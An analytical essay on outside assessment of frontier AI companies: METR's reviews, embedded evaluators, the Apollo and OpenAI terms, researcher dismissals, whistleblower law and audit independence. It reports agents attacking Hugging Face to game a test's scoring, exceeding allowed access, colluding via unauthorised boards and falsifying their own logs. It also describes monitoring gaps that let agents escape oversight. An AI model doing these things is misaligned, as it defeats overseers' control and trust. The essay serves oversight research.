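METR had more control over this text than over its evaluation of Sol, which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve. None of the four companies had a right to approve the industry-wide report. They saw a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response. However, the companies kept a good deal of influence in other ways:

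- A company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, at any point before it approved the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.
- Companies could remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says that some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
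- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explains that it depends on good working relationships with them.

METR is unusually frank about all this, and it stands by its conclusions. The companies would not have chosen to advertise the finding that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, so it is unlikely to result from their influence. But a customer or a regulator can't learn from the report which of the four companies has the worst problem. The right to leave silently could also bias the industry-wide picture, because the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to leave.

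METR has said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that later assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure. It lists a second exercise, covering August to October 2026. It now recommends that developers work with outsiders to examine whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up a company's own progress.

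### Investigation: the attack on Hugging Face

An investigator asks what happened in a particular incident and why. When a model has already done something harmful, investigators don't have to guess whether it would, which is an advantage over the other methods. The disadvantage is that an investigation starts too late to prevent the incident it examines.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the July attack. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material the investigators read came from the last week. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' instructions and reasoning were, whether they worked together and whether they tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI added a question about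 whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The question was fair, although a company in OpenAI's position would welcome a finding that the test was partly to blame.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI expanded the investigators' access. The company first offered two days on its premises at the end of July and a selection of about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators pointed out gaps in this evidence, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time. On the third visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts selected with a simple search for agents that had used a particular message board. By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by the agents, and had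 spoken to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR says that each return visit substantially deepened its understanding. If the work had ended after the first two days, the published account would have been a good deal worse, and readers would have had trouble telling.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It covered a longer period and revealed that the company did not learn of the attack until a week after it happened. But the outside examiners added several things.

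Outside examinations established how large the attack on Hugging Face was. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. People had previously thought only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

They also corrected the usual explanation of the motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, not, as many reports had said, to steal the answers to ExploitGym, the set of hacking problems that OpenAI was using to test them. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had found a way to produce the answers, but they believed that the scoring would check how they had got them and mark them down for cheating. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so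 the agents could have cheated successfully on the first day without attacking another company.

Agents that go to such lengths to deceive an imagined examiner might do the same with a real one. Developers should therefore worry about more than keeping the answers somewhere safer, which might have been enough if the agents had simply wanted the answers. The investigators found that many agents had looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsifications, apparently made as experiments.

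OpenAI's report left out the instructions it had given the agents, as Forlini noticed. METR's report fills some of this gap. OpenAI had told the agents to solve each problem only in the intended way, and that they would fail if they did anything else. So the agents knew that they were breaking the rules, and some acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In answer to OpenAI's extra question, METR agreed that the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible problem has a strong incentive to look for another way to pass.

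### What the investigators could not determine

The agreement excluded several important questions. The investigators were not to assess whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They were also not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own inquiry and planned remedies. The scope also excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May and their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had reported.

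These exclusions matter because the public probably cares more about whether such behaviour will happen again than about what the agents wrote to one another. METR could explain the agents' behaviour once they were running, but not why OpenAI had produced agents that behaved this way or whether its remedies would work. OpenAI's report discusses what went wrong and what the company has changed, but METR did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims.

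The investigators also could not experiment on the model most involved in the incident. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". OpenAI said it had since cut off access to this model, even for its own researchers. The investigators could only read what the agents had already written. With access, they might have repeated the test with solvable problems instead of impossible ones, or with different instructions, to see which change affected the agents' behaviour. METR could neither run the model nor analyse its training data, though it had argued in July that outsiders investigating such incidents should be able to do both, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

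Even with unlimited permission, three people could not have read over a thousand transcripts in six days, because many were millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that accounted for the other 5 per cent of the attackers.

METR already knew that agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts, and the agents in this investigation made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. These agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied about the incident, but could not rule it out and was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

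The counts of agents and messages are probably the most reliable part of the report, because the investigators could trace a random sample of messages back to the agents that sent them. They estimate that they had slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. The descriptions of what the agents were thinking are less reliable, since a model chose and summarised many of the examples. METR is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. It also says that without AI, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

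OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the report, and METR changed some of the emphasis and tone after the company commented. METR also admits that it worried a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The report is still damaging to OpenAI, and its main findings do not read as if METR was protecting the company. The report's narrow scope is a bigger problem than the editing.

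### Audit and abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as work in which auditors rigorously verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Those standards could be the company's own policies, the law or industry best practice. Verification and evaluation both require deep but secure access to non-public information.

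By this definition, none of the work described so far is an audit. METR's evaluation of Sol did not judge OpenAI's practices against a standard, and its reviews of Anthropic mostly judged whether an argument was convincing. The investigation of the attack excluded OpenAI's safeguards. The Frontier Risk Report comes closest because it looked at companies as a whole, but METR was assessing a danger, not the companies' compliance with any standard.

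Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider four kinds of risk: misuse of a model, unintended model behavior, theft or sabotage of models and data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. The evidence might include the models' internals, records of training and of how the company allocates its computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. They say auditors should choose their own measures instead of only confirming the results the company reported on its measures. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

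The main reason to examine so much of a company is to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, which occur when someone draws a conclusion about the whole company from a part or a simplified version of it. Such a conclusion can be wrong even when the finding about the part is sound, because risk comes from the way a company's software, hardware and management interact, and a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

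Last summer, for example, the attack on Hugging Face was at its height just over two weeks after METR reported, on 26 June, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not capable enough to automate AI research fully. METR's finding may well have been correct, but it would have been natural for a reader to conclude from it, wrongly, that OpenAI's AI was unlikely to cause serious trouble for a while.

The reader would have made several mistakes. The great majority of the attackers were copies of a different OpenAI model, which the company did not intend to release. The Sol agents that did take part were not running as they would for customers, because OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking. METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. A time horizon also describes what one agent can do alone, but these agents did things together that none could have done separately.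 They could work together because OpenAI's systems did not keep them apart as intended. Management decisions mattered too, because OpenAI replaced the server that the agents had crashed and then restarted its experiments.

METR avoided this mistake with Sol. It claimed only that the model lacked certain abilities, and it warned that a test before release could not settle the larger question. It came closer to an abstraction error when it treated OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" as a reassuring sign about the company's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment. Good monitoring in one part of a company is weak evidence of good monitoring in another. The monitoring of internal deployments had caught some incidents, but when the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. The company has since introduced what it calls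 "broader, more consistent visibility across the research environment", which suggests that its monitoring there had been patchy.

An auditor looking at the whole of OpenAI in June would have had reason to ask whether research models get the same scrutiny as products, whether test environments are really closed, who receives the alerts, and who can stop an experiment. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards for weeks, so there was evidence to find, and OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. But nobody can say that an audit would have prevented the attack. Auditors have to choose what to examine, and a team that spent its time on the security of customers' data might have missed the test environments completely.

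Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want serious incidents and major releases to prompt a new examination. Even a current audit would depend to some extent on the company's honesty, because auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest of the paper's proposed assurance levels, which Brundage and colleagues accept is not yet feasible.

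## What assessors may see, whom they may question and what they may publish

How much an assessor has to take on trust depends on what the developer lets it see. An assessor who can only type questions into a finished model has to believe the company about nearly everything else. Reading training records and talking to engineers would let the assessor check much of it. Assessors also need permission to publish so that their findings can inform people outside the company. Developers decide what assessors may see and publish, usually in a contract.

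### Four degrees of access

The simplest kind of access is querying a model, which means sending it prompts and reading its answers. Most outside testing has worked this way. OpenAI says that outsiders have tested early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, and that for GPT-5 they tested for deception, hacking, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods. Querying can refute a claim such as "the model won't explain how to make a nerve agent" with one bad answer, but it can't do much to confirm the claim, because the assessor has tried only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

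Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for giving assessors deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that a tester who sees only the outputs can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and somebody who steals the model can run it without the filter. The results can also mislead, because a model may behave well in a test for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

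They also wanted assessors to be able to inspect a model's internals, including its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and the intermediate values it computes while working on a prompt. With this access, an assessor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. The assessor can also train the model a little further. Safety training often teaches a model to withhold an ability without removing it, and brief retraining may bring the ability back. An assessor with access to the internals can therefore test whether a model is able to do something dangerous, while querying mostly tests whether it does so when asked.

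Assessors can also learn from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research on OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training. A tendency to scheme can also grow during training and then disappear from view because the model learns to hide it. An assessor who saw only the finished model would miss this. Sharing checkpoints needn't be expensive, since a developer can let outsiders query them in the same way as a released model.

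The third degree of access is to read the company's records, such as training data, code, test results, incident logs and minutes. Assessors can use these to check claims about what the company did. Anthropic, for example, has reported that in 8 per cent of training episodes a technical error partly rewarded a model for what it wrote in its private reasoning. Nobody could have learned that figure by talking to the model. Records can also show what an accurate statistic leaves out. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of traffic from its internal agents, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor with a list of the exemptions could have asked about those tests beforehand.

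Finally, an assessor can interview staff to find out whether anyone reads the alerts, or whether people still follow a rule when a launch is near. Interviews also help the assessor decide which records to ask for. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking technical staff whether they expect current methods of aligning models to keep working for the next three, six and twelve months. Documents are unlikely to contain a candid answer to that question. But staff can be mistaken, frightened or loyal to the company, so an assessor should compare what they say with the records and with test results.

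These degrees of access complement one another. An assessor can't tell from a model's weights whether the company reads its alerts, and even an honest engineer may not know how the model would behave after retraining.

### The case for working inside the company

Embedded assessment combines these kinds of access. In Charnock and colleagues' version, independent assessors usually work in the developer's offices, with access comparable to that of senior alignment researchers or employees who do similar risk assessments.

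The best argument for giving assessors access to a company's internal systems is that some safeguards can be tested properly only while they are running. In a three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026, METR examined monitoring that covered only agents that the system labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. METR found that changing a single setting removed the label, so that an agent's activity escaped monitoring. The system also missed everything done by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. Anthropic fixed that fault less than 24 hours after METR found it. METR thought that the labelling flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Assessors would not have found it by questioning Claude, and a document explaining how the monitoring was supposed to work might well have concealed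 it.

Charnock and colleagues also expect embedded assessment to be more secure than giving the same access remotely, even though it puts outsiders in the building. An assessor on a company laptop in a supervised room doesn't need to keep a password on another organisation's network, where somebody could steal it, as somebody stole a key from METR in March. Embedded assessors can also ask follow-up questions immediately and start work on an incident without first negotiating a contract.

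Developers have reasons to hesitate before letting assessors in. Assessors may overhear secrets unrelated to their work and later take a job with a rival. The paper suggests limiting what they can take out of the building and requiring a cooling-off period before they can join a competitor. American law already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. Assessors' reports can also be used as evidence. A federal court once ordered Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach at the bank, and the same could happen to an AI developer that invited a candid assessment. While assessments are voluntary, only the developers that agree to them run this risk. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to live with the risk, since assessments are partly meant to find improprieties.

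The case for embedding is persuasive, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper relies on two short engagements, METR's in March and the six-day investigation at OpenAI. According to the paper, no known embedded assessment has tested the security controls on internal agents. Much of the remaining support comes from analogies with nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses, where inspectors have legal authority. An American slaughterhouse can't operate without a federal inspector present, but an AI developer can ask its assessors to leave and carry on as before.

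### Seven choices and what the paper recommends

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its assessors should settle before they start, and give an answer to each.

1. What may the assessors examine? They should cover at least the monitoring of agents inside the company, the limits on what those agents can reach, and the alignment of the models.
2. How do they gather information? They should test live systems, question staff and read documents. The company should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the assessors what the reason is.
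3. How long do they stay? They should stay continuously, because models and safeguards change too quickly for a finding to last.
4. When do they investigate? A serious incident or an important change should prompt a targeted investigation. Periodic reviews are a stopgap for companies that can't yet host a permanent team.
5. What terms govern the work? The agreement should settle access, security and independence in advance, and protect assessors from legal action over work within its scope.
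6. What do they publish? They should publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company may redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the assessors should say whether the redactions matter to their conclusions.
7. Who hears about a serious problem? A named senior employee should have to answer for the company's response, and unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body.

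The right to publish is probably the most important of these. The paper discusses an "exit clause" that would let a developer withdraw and block an unwelcome report, and says this might encourage more companies to take part. But the clause would bias the published record in the same way as the right to withdraw silently from METR's Frontier Risk Report, and the recommendations sensibly leave it out.

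The paper proposes that the most serious unresolved concerns should go to a government body, but only as a later extension of the scheme, because this may be hard to arrange while companies take part voluntarily. Until then, an assessor who discovers something alarming and gets no response from the board can do little except publish.

### What Anthropic has arranged

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could redact information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to someone else or a security risk, but it could not redact findings just because it disliked them. The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also host independent evaluators, with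 "employee-like access".

In private, however, both companies had sought significant control by mid-October over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic then became more flexible. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessors.

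Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

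These terms come close to what Amodei promised. The exception for architecture could still cause trouble, because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning appears as readable text. Charnock and colleagues list the effect of new designs on monitoring among the things embedded assessors could measure. Without seeing the design, METR can still test this effect, but it will have more difficulty predicting how the next model will behave.

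Anthropic has three tiers of access for assessors, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. Assessors in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do a narrowly defined piece of work and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The lowest tier therefore doesn't meet Anthropic's own conditions for outside evaluators of frontier models, which include the freedom to publish without prior restraint.

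The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in that tier, and it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio therefore has the least freedom to describe what it finds, even though it is assessing the area where Anthropic admitted an eleven-month gap in its filters. Details about biological weapons can be dangerous, but a power to redact them would have been enough. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

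### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI had tried a stricter arrangement before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its monitoring of internal agents. Both worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. It could redact sensitive information from the broad summary released to the public, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more transparency in future.

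On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe their tasks:

- Apollo Research will place six people in OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
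- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training.
- Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help to monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

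Transluce is investigating a useful question, because a company's alignment tests can miss a great deal. Charnock and colleagues cite a reward-seeking Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, even though Anthropic's automated tests had found no severe misalignment in it. Goodfire's work may be just as valuable, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He has a point, because an assessor whose main job is to help the engineers isn't holding them to account.

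Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. To do so, Apollo can query checkpoints and see the relevant code, data and training results, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo will produce two reports, one on training incentives and one on testing, internal use and detection.

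The rules on staff are much tighter. Apollo may question only employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

If an engineer mentioned that nobody reads the monitoring alerts at weekends, Apollo could look for logs that show the same thing and publish what it found. If the logs were inconclusive, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer said.

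There is a reasonable case for attestation, because one employee's casual remark may be wrong and publishing it would be unfair to the company. Even considered answers can be wrong, as METR found when Anthropic had to correct what it had said about its training. But attestation also means that Apollo may have to tell OpenAI what an employee revealed before publishing it. With a short list of approved interviewees, OpenAI could often guess who had spoken, and an engineer who understood this might say less.

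The two companies' arrangements differ most in how they treat conversations with staff:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, with a pledge of ongoing access | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about covert subversion, for agreed models and periods |
| Staff | May share information as with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Only approved employees, unless OpenAI is involved |
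| Information withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever is infeasible to share, a security risk or protected intellectual property |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise | Apollo's own conclusions; OpenAI can request redactions, including of evidence, and must attest to staff remarks that Apollo can't verify |

If Apollo and OpenAI disagree about a redaction, Apollo can publicly explain how the redaction affects the conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. That puts some pressure on OpenAI, but a reader who can't see the evidence will struggle to judge who is right. The grounds for withholding information are also broad, because almost any useful fact about how a company trains its models could count as intellectual property.

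### Is this employee-level access?

Many safety researchers think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks the assessors are well chosen, but he agrees that it falls short of the promise. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as support for its White House Accord commitments and did not mention what Altman had said in September.

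OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

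Few outsiders have ever seen the rewards and reasoning from a frontier developer's training runs, and Apollo may learn more about hidden misbehaviour from this access than it would from Slack. Ordinary employees can't see everything either. But it's fairer to compare Apollo with the employees who assess risks for OpenAI, and it's hard to imagine them needing the company's permission before a colleague could tell them about a problem.

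The restrictions also make the pilot poorly suited to finding a danger that nobody thought to put in the contract, since an assessor would be most likely to come across one in Slack messages and unplanned conversations. The pilot is still well suited to checking claims that OpenAI has already agreed to have checked.

### The dismissal of three researchers

Around 1 October, between Altman's pledge and the pilot, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

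The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done or when, and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni says he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

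On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and its safety bodies. They wrote that they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, and that they were not the source of a press report about new model designs that are harder to monitor. Wang had also told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers keep talking to their counterparts elsewhere. They also asked it to explain clearly how employees may work with outside organisations.

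OpenAI answered the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It said it remained committed to embedding assessors, and a staff memo expressed strong agreement with the letter's recommendations.

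The public still doesn't know what information the three supposedly mishandled, who received it, or which rule they broke. OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, and the researchers have not produced evidence that executives approved their conversations. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has treated other employees more leniently for similar conduct. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can find a real violation and punish it more severely if it considers the employee a nuisance.

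The evidence for a pretext is circumstantial. All three had recently criticised OpenAI or warned publicly about the dangers of AI, and the company has dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recorded two such dismissals in 2024. One of those researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says that the leak was an excuse and that he lost his job for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz concedes, though, that companies often have legal and ethical reasons not to discuss why they dismissed somebody. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but the company signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later. Even so, the list of approved interviewees shows that some of the limits are restrictive.

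### Why assessors need staff who can speak

The dismissals matter to outside oversight even if OpenAI was right about all three. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, according to the researchers' letter as reported in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Many employees evidently have concerns, and some know things that an assessor would want to hear. They have now seen a colleague lose his job, by his account for how he talked to an assessor, and they don't know what he did wrong, so the safest response is to say as little as possible.

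Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. An assessor may not notice, because an interview with a frightened employee can look much like one with an employee who has nothing to report. The problem is worse when the company approves the list of interviewees, because it is unlikely to volunteer its most worried engineers and the assessor can't know who is missing.

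Private interviews, which METR proposed in October, would help, but companies have neglected them before. The inquiry into Altman's conduct after his brief removal in 2023 gave employees no way to share information confidentially, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites. Clear written rules would also help, because employees who know exactly what is forbidden can speak freely about the rest. OpenAI could publish such rules without revealing anything about the three dismissals.

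### What the law protects

Californian law gives AI employees some protection, but little of it covers talking to an assessor. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting serious dangers, or use a contract to stop them. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

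The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, to the employee's superiors, and to colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't mention outside assessors, so an engineer who tells METR that the company's monitoring is dangerously inadequate may have no protection under this act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

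The three researchers probably did the kind of work the act covers. It would be hard to argue that the act protects anything they told METR, but it might protect the warnings they gave their superiors if those concerned a sufficiently serious danger. An employee who sues has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI could not win such a case by citing an unspecified breach of trust.

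California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, because it protects anyone who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a superior. However, much of what worries safety researchers is legal. For example, a company may not break any law by training a model whose reasoning nobody can read.

Since August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of its AI Act. They also protect contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The rules are most useful to people who work in Europe, but OpenAI and Anthropic employ most of their researchers in California. A US bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers from AI, even if no law has been broken.

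Embedded assessors have less legal protection than the employees they interview, because they work for another organisation and the protections in California's AI act don't apply to them. A federal statute lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't stop a developer from ending the assessment. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the assessment agreement preserve assessors' whistleblowing rights, make exceptions to its confidentiality rules, and forbid retaliation by the developer or the assessor's employer. The developer has to agree to those clauses before the assessment starts, when neither side knows what the assessors will find.

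## What makes an assessor independent

An assessor is independent to the extent that the company it examines cannot reward, punish or replace it. An embedded assessor who wants whistleblowing rights, for example, has to ask the developer for them, and the developer can refuse and invite somebody else. Most people who examine a company at its invitation are in a similar position.

Under this definition, independence depends on what a company could do, whether or not it ever does it. Many assessors would report honestly even if it meant losing a client. However, outsiders can find out who pays an assessor but can't see how honest the assessor is. An assessor can also be completely independent of OpenAI and still lack the skill to evaluate its models.

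### Four channels of influence

A company can influence an assessor in at least four ways:

- **Money.** The company can pay fees, make grants, invest in the assessor or give it free services, and it can stop.
- **Selection.** If companies choose their own assessors, the lenient ones get more work, even if nobody ever asks for a favourable report.
- **Continued access.** The company can refuse to show a critical assessor its next model.
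- **Movement of staff.** An assessor may hope for a job at the company, or may have friends there from an earlier one.

An assessor that removes one source of company influence can still be subject to others. A charity that refuses all fees, for example, may still need the company's permission to do its work.

Embedding auditors in a company probably strengthens their personal ties to its staff, even if nobody changes jobs. Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But embedding also gives assessors valuable access, so rotating the individual assessors would be better than keeping them out of the building.

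### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that it matters who selects and pays an assessor comes from factory audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reported to the state's pollution control board.

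The scheme already had safeguards. The board certified the auditors and reconsidered each certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Still, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the results were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

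The researchers and the board took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, and put a random half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
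4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. The colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19 per cent of the re-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

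The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest firms.

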